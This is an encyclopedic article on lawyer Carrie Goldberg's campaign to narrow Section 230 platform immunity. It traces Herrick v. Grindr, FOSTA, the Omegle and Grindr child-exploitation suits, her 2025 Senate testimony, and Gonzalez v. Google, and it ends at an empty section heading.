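# Carrie Goldberg's campaign to reform or repeal Section 230

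## Section 230 and Herrick v. Grindr, the lawsuit that began the campaign

Carrie Goldberg is an American lawyer whose Brooklyn firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, represents people seriously harmed through websites and apps, many of them victims of stalking or sexual exploitation. Since 2017 she has argued in court, in print and before Congress that judges give technology companies far more protection than Congress wrote into Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Her campaign began with her client Matthew Herrick's lawsuit against the dating app Grindr. He lost, and the way he lost has shaped much of what she has argued since.

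### The statute and Zeran v. AOL

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230) is part of the Communications Decency Act. Under its main provision, subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Interactive computer services include websites, apps and social networks, commonly called platforms. An information content provider is anyone who creates or develops the material, in whole or in part, so a platform has no protection for material it writes or helps to develop. Subsection (c)(2) protects platforms that take down objectionable material in good faith.

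"Publisher" is a term from defamation law. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel in its pages even if nobody there knew of it, while a distributor, such as a bookshop or newsstand, is liable only if it knew. In the early 1990s judges had to decide which of these an online message board resembled. A federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York state court treated Prodigy, another online service, as a publisher because it screened its boards and advertised that it did. A company that moderated its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did not, and Congress passed Section 230 to remove that added risk.

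It was unclear whether the new law also protected a company that knew about a libel and left it up. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered that question in a case with facts similar to Herrick's. In April 1995, someone used an AOL bulletin board to post fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man. Zeran called AOL repeatedly, but new postings kept appearing, and at the worst point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for negligence, arguing that it had a duty to act promptly once it had notice of the hoax.

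In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit ruled for AOL. He reasoned that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so a law that forbids treating AOL as a publisher also forbids distributor liability. He also thought liability upon notice was unworkable. Each complaint would force a company to investigate quickly and make a legal judgment, and because only leaving a message up carried a risk, the company would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. On this reading, Section 230 bars any suit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw a posting, even if the claim is called negligence. *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article in the Journal of Internet Law, argued that the Fourth Circuit was wrong, but most federal appeals courts went on to read the statute broadly.

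A platform that wins on a motion to dismiss also avoids discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and dismisses the case if they do not add up to a valid claim. Someone suing a software company rarely knows how the software works, and discovery is usually the only way to find out.

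### The profiles, the complaints and the suit

Herrick joined Grindr, an app that matches gay and bisexual men by interests and location, in 2011. He met a boyfriend through it in June 2015 and deactivated his account that November. The two separated in October 2016. According to Herrick's complaint, the former boyfriend then set up Grindr profiles with Herrick's photographs and used them to send strangers to Herrick's home and the restaurant where he worked, telling some of them to treat any refusal as part of an act. Herrick made fourteen police reports and obtained a family court order against the man, but the visits continued.

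Accounts differ on how many men sought Herrick out in person. Goldberg and her co-counsel, Tor Ekeland, put the number at over 1,100 in five months, and as many as 16 in a day, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their 2019 request for Supreme Court review. Judge Valerie Caproni, who heard the case in federal court, took 1,100 as the number of users who had responded to the profiles, many of whom then sought Herrick out in person. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, a 2019 article for the legal site Lawfare, Goldberg gave a figure of more than 1,400 men over ten months, and up to 23 in a day. The longer period may account for the higher total.

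The counts of complaints to Grindr also differ, but they are easier to reconcile. Goldberg wrote in Lawfare that there were about 50. Goldberg and Ekeland counted roughly 50 before the suit and 50 more between late January and March 2017. Their total fits Caproni's figure of about 100 and the "over 100 times" in *Matthew Herrick v Grindr LLC* (2019), a page on the case by Goldberg's firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC. No court tested these numbers. All the accounts agree that Grindr sent only automated replies. The impersonator also used two smaller dating apps, Scruff and Jack'd. Scruff removed the profiles and blocked his IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and Jack'd banned him.

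Herrick sued in New York state court on January 27, 2017. The same day a judge, without hearing Grindr's side, issued a temporary order requiring the company to "immediately disable all impersonating profiles". Goldberg has stressed that this suit began as an attempt to stop ongoing harm, whereas most Section 230 suits seek money for past injuries. Grindr moved the case to federal court on February 8, and the order lapsed soon afterwards. At a hearing that month, Grindr's lawyer agreed with Caproni that the company could block the man only by his account's email address, so he could continue by using a different one. Caproni refused to extend the order because she thought Section 230 probably barred the central claims and the rest were weak.

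Herrick then filed an amended complaint with fourteen claims. Caproni dismissed all but one on January 25, 2018, and the last, for copyright infringement, three weeks later. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, affirmed on March 27, 2019. It ruled by summary order, a short ruling that does not bind later courts.

### A defective product

Goldberg expected Grindr to rely on Section 230 and drafted around it. According to her account in Lawfare, she avoided suing for defamation or over anything the former boyfriend had written. She instead used product liability law, which holds manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. The first complaint, according to the court papers, alleged negligence, failure to warn, emotional distress and misleading business practices. Her account does not mention that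 the claims for defective design and manufacture were added only in the amended complaint, after Caproni had refused to extend the temporary order.

Goldberg argued that Grindr is a product, standard software that a company designs and supplies to millions of people, and that it was defective because it could not recognize an abusive user and keep him out. In her firm's words, "If you can't control your product, it's dangerous." She also argued that the danger was foreseeable, calling it "an arithmetic certainty" that an app that uses location to bring strangers together offline would have some users who were stalkers or rapists. Grindr could have guarded against them, she argued, because tools to match photographs, block devices and verify users were in common use and its competitors had acted. On her account, Grindr had broken a manufacturer's duty to build a reasonably safe product and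 warn of its dangers, and Section 230 does not apply because that duty has nothing to do with publishing.

Goldberg's second argument was that Grindr itself had generated information about Herrick's location. Men had shown him screens giving their distance from him, even though he no longer used the app. She could not explain how the app produced these distances. The cause might have been a data leak or software that fakes a phone's location, and she wrote that finding out is "what discovery is for".

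### The courts' answer

Both courts applied the usual three-part test. Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an interactive computer service, the claim rests on information from someone else, and the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information. Herrick's lawyers conceded the first part at the February hearing but later tried to dispute it.

On the second, Caproni traced the harm to the former boyfriend's profiles and messages. She treated Grindr's menus, sorting and location tools as "neutral assistance", lawful in themselves and equally available to honest and dishonest users. She contrasted them with the roommate-finding site in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which had required users to answer questions that were potentially illegal under housing law. Herrick's counsel had weakened the mapping argument at the February hearing by agreeing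 that Grindr did not have Herrick's location, because the app was not on his phone, and that the visitors learned where he was from the impersonator's messages. The Second Circuit also concluded that any location data must have come from the former boyfriend.

The third part, whether the duty Herrick wanted to enforce came from Grindr's role as a publisher, decided the case. Caproni wrote that the missing safety features mattered to him only because they would have made the false profiles harder to post or easier to remove, and that posting and removing are what publishers do. She relied on two earlier appeals. In *Doe v. MySpace*, the Fifth Circuit had rejected a claim that a social network should have had better barriers between adults and children. In *Doe v. Backpage.com*, the First Circuit had treated the design of a classified-advertising site, including its failure to verify telephone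 numbers, as editorial choices.

She rejected the warning claims on similar grounds. She reasoned that a warning that people could misuse Grindr to impersonate others would be about user content, and that requiring one was no different from requiring Grindr to edit that content. Herrick's best precedent was *Doe v. Internet Brands*, in which the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modeling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims. But those men had posted nothing on the site, and its owner had learned about them from an outside source.

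Goldberg describes the ruling differently. In an interview with Hendrix, *What Carrie Goldberg Has Learned from Suing Big Tech* (2026), she paraphrased Caproni as reasoning that "if not for this malicious user, none of this would've happened", and that Section 230 therefore protected Grindr totally. That would be a but-for test, which asks only whether the harm would have happened without the user's part in it. Such a rule would be hard to defend, since almost every injury on a platform depends on something a user did. Caproni's stated test was about the source of the duty, though her opinion does quote the *Backpage* decision on harm that would not exist "but for the content of the postings". The two tests may still give much the same results in practice. If every duty to prevent harm by users counts as a publisher's duty, few claims that fail a but-for test will pass Caproni's.

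Goldberg's critics thought the suit was really about content. In the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit* (2019), the law professor Eric Goldman called it "an easy Section 230 case" about the publication of fake dating information, and thought Goldberg had ended up strengthening the law she wanted to weaken. Rosenfeld, Doran and Miller (2019), whose law firm had filed a brief supporting Grindr for an industry association, concluded in *Grindr and Armslist Cases Reaffirm Core Protections for User-Generated Content* that plaintiffs may not "plead around" the statute by attacking a site's design. Techdirt's *Section 230 Holds On As Grindr Gets To Use It* (2019) argued that a win for Herrick, however sympathetic he was, would have meant fewer online services and more censorship.

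### What Grindr would have had to do

The amended complaint listed features that Grindr lacked, and the dispute looks different depending on the feature. Some are content moderation in the ordinary sense. Image-recognition software would have searched for profiles with Herrick's picture, and keyword searches would have scanned private messages. Both involve examining what a user has uploaded and removing it if it is false. If Section 230 covers a refusal to take down a reported posting, as *Zeran* held, it is difficult to see why it would not also cover a failure to buy software that finds such postings.

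Blocking a phone by its hardware number, or refusing connections through services that disguise a user's location, keeps a person out whatever he intends to write, and nobody has to read a profile to do it. For these measures, Goldberg's description of a product that could not exclude an abusive user fits the facts quite well. To hold that Section 230 still applied, the courts also had to treat deciding who may post as part of deciding what gets posted. That reasoning is defensible, because the profiles were Grindr's reason to ban the man, and a ban would have helped Herrick only by keeping new ones off the app. But it leaves very little room for design claims against an app like Grindr, which consists largely of profiles and messages, since most of its safety features work by keeping some of them away from somebody. Caproni accepted this consequence, writing that the statute applies "at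 both the individual and systemic or architectural level".

The courts' reasoning seems weakest on the failure-to-warn claim. A general notice that Grindr had no reliable way to exclude people it had banned would not have changed or removed any profile, and it would have been Grindr's own statement about its own software. But the claim had a plainer weakness on causation. As the Second Circuit also pointed out, Herrick had left the app a year before the harassment began, so warning him when he signed up in 2011 would have changed nothing. A notice to the men answering the profiles might have made some of them suspicious, but the panel discussed causation only for a warning to Herrick.

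The conduct of Scruff and Jack'd supports Goldberg's claim that Grindr could have done more at modest cost, but it also helps Goldman's argument that Section 230 makes services bolder in fighting such attacks because it protects them when they do. All three companies could invoke the law, and by Herrick's account only Scruff and Jack'd helped.

Caproni did not decide whether an app is a "product", the part of Herrick's theory that sounds most novel. Both parties seemed to accept that product liability can apply to standard, mass-downloaded software, and she left the question open because Section 230 had already disposed of the product liability claims. Section 230 was also not the only reason Herrick lost. His claims for fraud, negligent misrepresentation, broken promises, deceptive practices and false advertising all failed on ordinary grounds. Grindr's terms of service disclaimed any duty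 to monitor users, and Herrick could have suffered the same harassment without ever having read them.

### The petition and Justice Thomas

On August 7, 2019, Goldberg and Ekeland asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide two questions. The first was whether Section 230(c)(1), which protects platforms from "traditional publication torts" such as defamation, also bars claims for product liability, negligence, fraud and failure to warn. The second was whether the section is an affirmative defense, which a defendant must plead and prove, and therefore the wrong basis for granting a motion to dismiss.

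On the first question, Goldberg and Ekeland argued that the appeals courts disagreed, citing the conflict between the Ninth Circuit's *Internet Brands* decision and the ruling in *Herrick*. The conflict was real but narrow, since the Second Circuit had distinguished *Internet Brands* on its facts rather than rejecting it. Their argument on the second question had some support in precedent, because AOL had pleaded Section 230 as an affirmative defense in *Zeran*, although it too won on the pleadings, without any exchange of evidence. But Goldberg and Ekeland accepted that a judge may dismiss early when the complaint shows that the statute applies, and the Second Circuit had said that Herrick's did. The procedural question therefore depends on the first one. Herrick needed discovery to prove his design claim if such a claim is distinct from a content claim, but otherwise discovery would have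 made no difference.

The Lawfare article appeared a week later and brought the case to a wider public. Goldberg wrote that Congress had expected platforms to police themselves and that, without the threat of liability, companies like Grindr "really don't care about who gets hurt". Other businesses buy insurance and make their products safer because injured customers can sue them. She called Section 230 a government subsidy to the industry that least needs or deserves one, and concluded that if the Supreme Court would not fix it, legislators must. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group that had backed Herrick on appeal, took a similar view of the law's purpose. In *Grindr User Asks Supreme Court to Hear Dating App Abuse Case* (2019), it recalled arguing that Congress meant to encourage platforms to police themselves, not to give them "carte blanche to ignore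 harassment and abuse".

Grindr waived its right to respond to the petition, Lexis Legal News (2019) reported, and the Supreme Court denied it on October 7 in a one-sentence order, *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). Such a denial sets no precedent and implies no view of the merits. In her testimony to a House subcommittee, Goldberg (2021), in *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, estimated that her firm had spent over a million dollars' worth of lawyers' time on the case. She told Hendrix that the theory "crashed and burned", but courts elsewhere have since accepted versions of it.

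A year after the Supreme Court refused to hear *Herrick*, Justice Clarence Thomas took up Goldberg's complaint. He did so in a statement on the Court's decision not to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*, a dispute between two makers of filtering software. The Court's *Order List* (2020) prints the statement in full. Thomas argued that lower courts had relied on the purpose of Section 230 at the expense of its words. He suggested that the plain text protects a company that unknowingly leaves up illegal content, which implies that *Zeran* went too far in protecting companies that know. He also objected to the use of Section 230 against product-defect claims, citing *Herrick* as a design claim about a dating app that "allegedly lacked basic safety features to prevent harassment and impersonation". Narrowing the immunity, he wrote, would not make companies liable but "simply would give plaintiffs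 a chance to raise their claims", a passage quoted in Justia's *Justice Clarence Thomas Details the Potential Dangers of Granting Sweeping Immunity*. Goldberg made the same point to Congress the following year.

Goldberg mistakenly called the statement "a dissent" in that testimony. Thomas agreed with the decision not to hear *Malwarebytes*, and wrote only to explain why the Court should consider the scope of Section 230 in a suitable later case. No other justice joined him, and the statement has no legal force. (Thomas did dissent in 2024, when the Court declined to hear another Section 230 case, *Doe v. Snap, Inc*.) Goldman, in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, thought the statement was wrong in substance and procedurally improper, because no party had briefed the questions Thomas discussed. Thomas himself had given the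 lack of briefing as a reason not to settle them yet. Goldberg took the statement as an invitation. She wrote on Twitter that the Court needed a good case and "I got three on deck." C.A. Goldberg, PLLC reprinted the post on its website.

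## FOSTA and how much a platform must know: A.M. v. Omegle and Doe v. Grindr

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, became law in April 2018, while Herrick's case was on appeal. It made an exception to Section 230 for some victims of sex trafficking. Goldberg has since relied on it in two lawsuits against companies that matched children with adult strangers. Her suit against Omegle, a video-chat site, survived two motions to dismiss and ended with the site closing permanently. Her suit against Grindr failed before discovery. Both suits depended partly on what the company knew, and in 2025 Goldberg told the Senate that a strict knowledge requirement could hurt victims more than Section 230 does.

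### The exception Congress wrote

Congress passed FOSTA in response to *Doe v. Backpage.com*, the 2016 First Circuit decision that Caproni followed in *Herrick*. Traffickers had advertised the plaintiffs on Backpage when they were minors. The court dismissed their suit under Section 230 even though they had plausibly alleged that Backpage structured its site to help traffickers, as Goldberg recounted in a 2025 petition to the Supreme Court.

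FOSTA lets a trafficking victim sue a platform under 18 U.S.C. § 1595, but only "if the conduct underlying the claim constitutes a violation of section 1591", the criminal trafficking law. Section 1595 on its own lets a victim sue a trafficker, or anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. Section 1591 generally applies only to people who act knowingly. A hotel can therefore be liable because it should have known that guests were trafficking a child, while a website in the same position keeps its Section 230 protection unless its own conduct amounts to the crime.

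Some judges found that result too odd to be what Congress meant. For that reason, a federal court in California let a suit against Twitter proceed on the "should have known" test. But in *Does v. Reddit* (2022) the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required actual knowledge and active participation. It held that a company that only turns "a blind eye" is not liable. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *M.H. v. Omegle* (2024), another child's suit against the site that Goldberg sued. It acknowledged, in a passage her petition quotes, that victims face a heavier burden against online services than against other defendants. The Ninth Circuit was still applying the *Reddit* test in August 2026, in a suit against the company WebGroup.

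The *Reply Brief* (2025) in Goldberg's Supreme Court case called such requirements "atextual" and argued that they restore the loophole Congress passed FOSTA to close. The "atextual" claim is hard to accept, because FOSTA's own text contains the link to the criminal law. Goldberg had a better argument in the Omegle case, where she pointed out that part of the criminal law does not require actual knowledge.

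Most critics of FOSTA have argued that it goes too far. Sex workers and civil liberties groups warned that sites would remove anything connected with consensual sex work, and that sex workers would lose the places where they screened clients and told each other about dangerous ones. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote. Prosecutors hardly used the new federal crime that FOSTA created for sites that promote prostitution. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted one case by March 2021. Prosecutors had seized Backpage under older laws, days before FOSTA took effect.

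Eric Goldman also objects to the drafting. Congress combined two bills to make FOSTA, and he called the result a "mess" in *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal*. One gap is that the exception covers state prosecutions for trafficking but not civil suits under state trafficking laws. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, testified alongside Goldberg in 2025. Responding to the free-speech objection, she said the industry had predicted disaster and "we still have plenty of free speech" (Iyer, 2025, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press), but that does not answer the point about sex workers' safety.

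### A.M. v. Omegle

Omegle was a free website that paired strangers at random for one-to-one chats. In 2014 it paired an eleven-year-old girl from Michigan, known in court as A.M., with Ryan Fordyce, a man in his late thirties. Over the next three years he forced her to send him sexual images, perform for him and his friends, and recruit other children. Canadian police raided his home in January 2018 and identified her from a school sweatshirt in the images.

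Goldberg's firm sued Omegle on behalf of A.M. in federal court in Oregon in 2021. Four of the eight claims were for defective or negligent design and failure to warn. They followed *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision about a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was travelling. Two boys died in a crash at 113 miles per hour after one of them opened the app to record their speed. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because Snap could have made the filter safer without altering anything its users posted. In *A.M. v. Omegle.com, LLC*, Judge Mosman (2022) remarked that one paragraph of the complaint "appears to be crafted with Lemmon in mind".

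The approach worked because Mosman held that Omegle could have met its alleged duty by not matching minors with adults, which would not have required it to review or remove anything. The danger came from the pairing itself, which happened before either person sent a message. He dismissed the claim under Oregon's trafficking law because FOSTA does not exempt state civil claims from Section 230. He also dismissed a claim under FOSTA's new criminal provision because the abuse had ended before Congress created it. He found the federal trafficking claim inadequate but let A.M. replead it.

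Within days of the Oregon ruling, a federal judge in Texas reached the opposite result in *Doe v. Snap*, a suit over a teacher's abuse of a student through Snapchat, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech’s Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims* reported. That case later drew Thomas's dissent. In its *Omegle lawsuit update*, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC used the Oregon ruling to argue to legislators that a reform limited to the largest internet companies would have left out Omegle.

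The Ninth Circuit decided *Reddit* before Omegle's second motion to dismiss, so A.M.'s lawyers had to plead a claim that the decision didn't bar. The Reddit plaintiffs had accused the company of benefiting from other people's trafficking, a claim that requires knowledge. A.M.'s lawyers argued that Omegle was also a trafficker itself. Under the part of § 1591 that covers traffickers, a defendant must knowingly recruit or solicit a person, but "reckless disregard" is enough for the facts that the person is under 18 and that someone will cause them to engage in a commercial sex act.

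Mosman accepted this in his second opinion in *A.M. v. Omegle.com LLC*, in February 2023. Omegle invited everyone to "Talk to Strangers!" and openly allowed children of 13 to use the site, so it knew that some of its users were minors. For more than five years it had also carried a notice that predators were known to use the site, and he thought the notice alone was enough to allege knowledge or reckless disregard of what would happen to some of those minors. The word "commercial" was harder to satisfy, since nobody had paid for A.M. He read it broadly, to cover money from advertisers who allegedly chose Omegle because of the sexual activity there. He compared the site to a free hotel that puts random guests in shared rooms, never checks their ages, advertises strip clubs and keeps receiving reports of child abuse.

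The same opinion also exposes a weak point in her design theory. A.M. had added a negligence claim in case Omegle turned out to be a service rather than a product, and Mosman dismissed it under Section 230. He reasoned that matching people would be useless if they could not then communicate, so the service consisted of both matching and publishing. That is equally true of the product, but he did not explain why matching was separate from publishing when Omegle was treated as a product and not when it was treated as a service, beyond noting that Oregon law distinguishes the two kinds of claim. Omegle raised its argument that it was not a product too late for that motion, and the court never ruled on it.

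According to *Written Testimony of Carrie Goldberg* (2025), her firm obtained about 60,000 documents in discovery, and Omegle settled and shut down on November 8, 2023, while she was taking depositions. A message on the site thanked A.M. "for opening my eyes to the human cost of Omegle". Goldberg told the senators that the documents had left Omegle with "no defense", but the case settled before trial, so no court tested that claim. The case shows what she means when she says that companies fear discovery more than damages. If the second motion had succeeded, A.M. would have had no discovery.

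### Doe v. Grindr

In April 2019 a 15-year-old autistic boy in Canada downloaded Grindr, said he was over 18, and, according to his complaint, was raped by four men on four consecutive days. Courts later sentenced three of the men. Goldberg sued Grindr on his behalf in March 2023, with claims for defective design, manufacture and warnings, negligence, misrepresentation and trafficking. The complaint alleged that Grindr promoted itself on TikTok and Instagram with videos of young-looking people in school settings, and that it had notice from news reports, lawsuits and more than 100 criminal cases that adults were finding children on the app.

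She also cited a 2018 study in the *Journal of Adolescent Health*, but her accounts of its findings differ. According to her testimony, the study found that half of sexually active gay boys had an adult from Grindr as their first partner. According to the petition, it found that more than half of these boys had used the app to meet adults for sex.

The trial judge dismissed all the claims in December 2023, reasoning that Doe and the men would never have met without content from users. Goldberg had been attacking this but-for test since *Herrick*. The Ninth Circuit rejected the test on appeal, but she still lost. In *Doe v. Grindr Inc*, Judge Ikuta wrote for a unanimous panel on February 18, 2025, that it was "analytically insignificant" whether the injuries would have happened but for Grindr's role as a publisher. The panel looked instead at the source of the duty. A duty to keep adults and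 children apart would require Grindr "to monitor third-party content and prevent adult communications to minors", which made it a publisher's duty.

The other state-law claims failed on related grounds. A platform must warn users about a specific danger it learns of independently of its publishing, as in *Internet Brands*, but not about "a general possibility of harm". Grindr's statement that it was designed to create a "safe and secure environment" was too vague to enforce, unlike a promise to take down a particular profile.

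The panel rejected the trafficking claim because it saw no facts showing that Grindr knowingly introduced children to adults. Doe had alleged in the complaint that the app matched people who had declared themselves over 18. The panel treated the social-media videos as general advertising and the revenue from advertisers as unconnected to any trafficking. Ikuta wrote that Grindr had at most "turned a blind eye".

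The facts explain some of the difference from *A.M.* Omegle let in 13-year-olds and posted a warning about predators, which made its knowledge easy to plead. Grindr had a weak age limit, so Goldberg had to use reports about other children to argue that it knew the limit was not working. Reckless disregard is a lower standard that suits this kind of evidence. But Ikuta quoted the word "knowingly" from the trafficking law and mentioned neither that standard nor Mosman's ruling, which Doe's lawyers had relied on in the trial court. This omission is the strongest ground for criticizing this part of the decision, though Doe might have lost anyway, since he also had to tie Grindr's income to a commercial sex act.

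The two rulings are difficult to reconcile on design. Mosman thought a site could stop matching children with adults without reviewing content, and Ikuta thought it could not. One distinction may be that Omegle paired people blindly, whereas Grindr uses locations and profiles that come from its users. But checking a customer's age at sign-up does not involve reading anyone's messages, and blocking Herrick's impersonator by his phone's hardware number would not have either. Goldberg argued in the petition that the panel had ignored the Ninth Circuit's recent statement that Section 230 applies only if moderation is "the only option" for meeting a duty. She listed alternatives such as verifying identities, turning off location-sharing by default and blocking the app near schools. As a published appeals decision, *Doe v. Grindr* binds trial judges in Oregon, so design claims like A.M.'s would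 now be much harder to win.

Goldman (2025) writes in *Ninth Circuit Says Section 230 Preempts “Defective Design” Claims* that the decision was important because it left the law unchanged after a year in which the same court had "poked new holes" in Section 230. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, also thought the decision was right, arguing that protecting dating apps and other intermediaries protects their users' speech.

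Goldberg asked the Supreme Court to hear the case on May 21, 2025. Grindr waived its right to respond, as it had in *Herrick*, but this time the Court asked for a response, which it does when at least one justice wants to look further. In her reply brief, Goldberg argued that Grindr had conceded in its response that the algorithms behind the matches were its own content, which Section 230 does not protect. The Supreme Court's docket, *John Doe v. Grindr Inc., et al* (2025), shows that the justices denied the petition on October 14. In an op-ed for The Hill the next month, which C.A. Goldberg, PLLC's *CAG in the news November 2025* (2025) reproduces in part, she wrote that she had asked the Court only to follow Section 230's text, not to erase the law.

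### The STOP CSAM bill and the 2025 testimony

The day after the Ninth Circuit ruled, Goldberg testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. One subject was the STOP CSAM bill, sponsored by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, which would let victims sue platforms over child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The committee had approved it unanimously in 2023, but it did not become law. Durbin said at the hearing that he and Hawley would reintroduce it in the coming weeks and that the wording was not final.

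Goldberg shared the sponsors' aim but opposed the draft. It covered platforms that intentionally or knowingly hosted, stored or made available CSAM, and it defined knowing as being aware of the specific material at issue. Goldberg argued that victims would almost never get past a motion to dismiss, for two reasons. First, platforms avoid finding out about the material by making reporting difficult, giving no receipts and failing to act on reports, and it is unclear when a company "knows" something that only its AI has read. Second, the evidence of what a company knew is in its own files, which a victim can see only in discovery. She attached letters from survivors and their families. A.M. wrote that her case would have failed if she had needed to plead that Omegle knew of her abuse at the time. One mother asked Congress to pass no bill rather than this one.

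To show the effect of the standard, Goldberg listed four defeats: *Doe v. Twitter*, *M.H. v. Omegle*, *Does v. Reddit* and *Doe v. Grindr*. The Twitter case is the most shocking and the least helpful to her argument. One boy had reported the video and sent Twitter his driver's license to prove his age, but the trial court still dismissed his trafficking claim. By her account, the court did so because Twitter had not actively participated in trafficking. The bill's test concerns knowing hosting, not trafficking, so a victim who has reported a specific video that stays up is the person most likely to satisfy it. The Ninth Circuit has since revived part of the case and affirmed the dismissal of the rest in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (Forrest, 2025).

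Her list of successes also has problems. It includes A.M.'s two sets of claims, five suits against Amazon for selling a chemical used in suicides, and *Neville v. Snap*, over counterfeit pills containing fentanyl. She presents them as cases that got past a motion to dismiss without a standard borrowed from criminal law. But Mosman did borrow one for A.M.'s trafficking claim, which survived because the criminal standard includes reckless disregard. The last two examples, from suits against Salesforce and the owner of Pornhub, are rulings on summary judgment, a later stage that normally follows discovery. The list does show that ordinary negligence and product claims can proceed without proof that a company knew about a particular victim.

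Goldberg asked for negligence as the standard, with recklessness as "the compromise". She defined recklessness as cases where a defendant "knew or should have known" it was creating a risk, but "should have known" is the usual language of negligence. Leary, who also preferred recklessness to knowledge, gave the stricter definition from criminal law in Iyer's transcript: conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Later in the hearing Goldberg went further than her written statement and said that strict liability should apply, because platforms are products. The choice matters most for material that nobody has reported:

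| Standard | What the victim must prove | If nobody has reported the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | The company knew of this image | The claim fails unless the company found the image itself |
| Recklessness | The company consciously ignored a serious risk | The claim can succeed if the company knew such images were common and did little |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have taken more care | The claim can succeed even if the company never considered the risk |
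| Strict liability | A defect in the product caused the injury | The company's care and knowledge do not matter |

The case for requiring actual knowledge begins with Wilkinson's argument in *Zeran* that a company liable for leaving material up, but not for taking it down, will delete too much. A negligence rule increases that pressure because the company can also be liable for material it has not seen. Goldberg answers that nobody hurt by failed brakes or a falling beam has to prove that the defendant knew beforehand. Her comparison fits a matching system, which the company builds, better than an image that a stranger uploads. On the other hand, CSAM is illegal everywhere in the United States, so a rule that makes companies quick to remove reported images would suppress less lawful speech than it would in a libel case.

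Private messages are the harder problem because a service with end-to-end encryption cannot read what its users send, and a negligence suit could treat that inability as the fault. Goldman, in *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM*, accused the plaintiffs in one such case of trying to eliminate encryption by holding services liable for crimes they could not see. Goldberg's testimony gives that fear some support. Making no exception for encrypted services, she opposed letting platforms argue in their defense that removing CSAM was technologically impossible, and wrote that a platform without the technology to remove it "is an inherently dangerous product" that should not be on the market.

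Goldberg's warning that an actual-knowledge standard would be "even more deadly to cases than Section 230 is" seems too strong. A new claim that is hard to prove does not by itself abolish the older ones, and she did not cite a clause in the bill that would. The more realistic danger is that judges would treat the new standard as the proper one for every suit over CSAM. Her best results have come from claims with lower standards, so she has more to lose from that than a victim who has no claim.

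## Gonzalez v. Google, product-design lawsuits and AI-generated content

The Supreme Court agreed to interpret Section 230 for the first time in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but decided the case in 2023 without doing so. Lower courts have continued to decide which claims concern a product's design and which concern its users' content. Goldberg's product-design theory has done much better since then than it did in *Herrick*, although other lawyers won the largest verdicts. She is now applying it to AI systems that generate the harmful material themselves.

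### Gonzalez and Taamneh

Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to such an attack. They argued that YouTube, which Google owns, had recommended Islamic State videos to users likely to be interested in them. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether Section 230 protects a platform when it recommends a user's video, or only when it hosts one. Google argued that every search engine and feed has to rank and select content, so a law that protected only hosting would protect very little.

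The next day the Court heard *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a suit against Twitter, Google and Facebook by the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The trial judge had dismissed it because the alleged facts did not amount to a valid claim, and the Ninth Circuit had revived it. In May 2023 the justices unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that they had not knowingly helped with the attack, and that their algorithms had treated Islamic State's posts like anyone else's. The Gonzalez family's complaint rested on much the same allegations, so in a short unsigned opinion the Court sent their case back to the Ninth Circuit without ruling on Section 230.

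Goldberg cited both decisions a year later in her written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Legislative Proposal to Sunset Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2024). In response to the objection that free expression would suffer without the law, she argued that courts turn away weak cases anyway. She quoted the Court's remark that the *Gonzalez* complaint stated "little, if any, plausible claim for relief".

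*Taamneh* supports her up to a point, since three large companies defeated a suit before discovery without using Section 230. But it took them nearly six years and a Supreme Court ruling, which a small website could not have afforded. The claim was also unusually hard to plead, because the Antiterrorism Act requires knowing help. Negligence requires only carelessness, which is often a question for a jury. *Ziencik v. Snap* (2023), which Goldberg cites in a footnote, is a better example. A federal judge in California found that Section 230 did not apply but still dismissed the negligence claim, because Snap had no duty to report harassers to the police.

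Courts still disagree about whether Section 230 covers platforms' recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore outside Section 230, but other appeals courts have treated recommending content as part of publishing.

### Design claims in the trial courts

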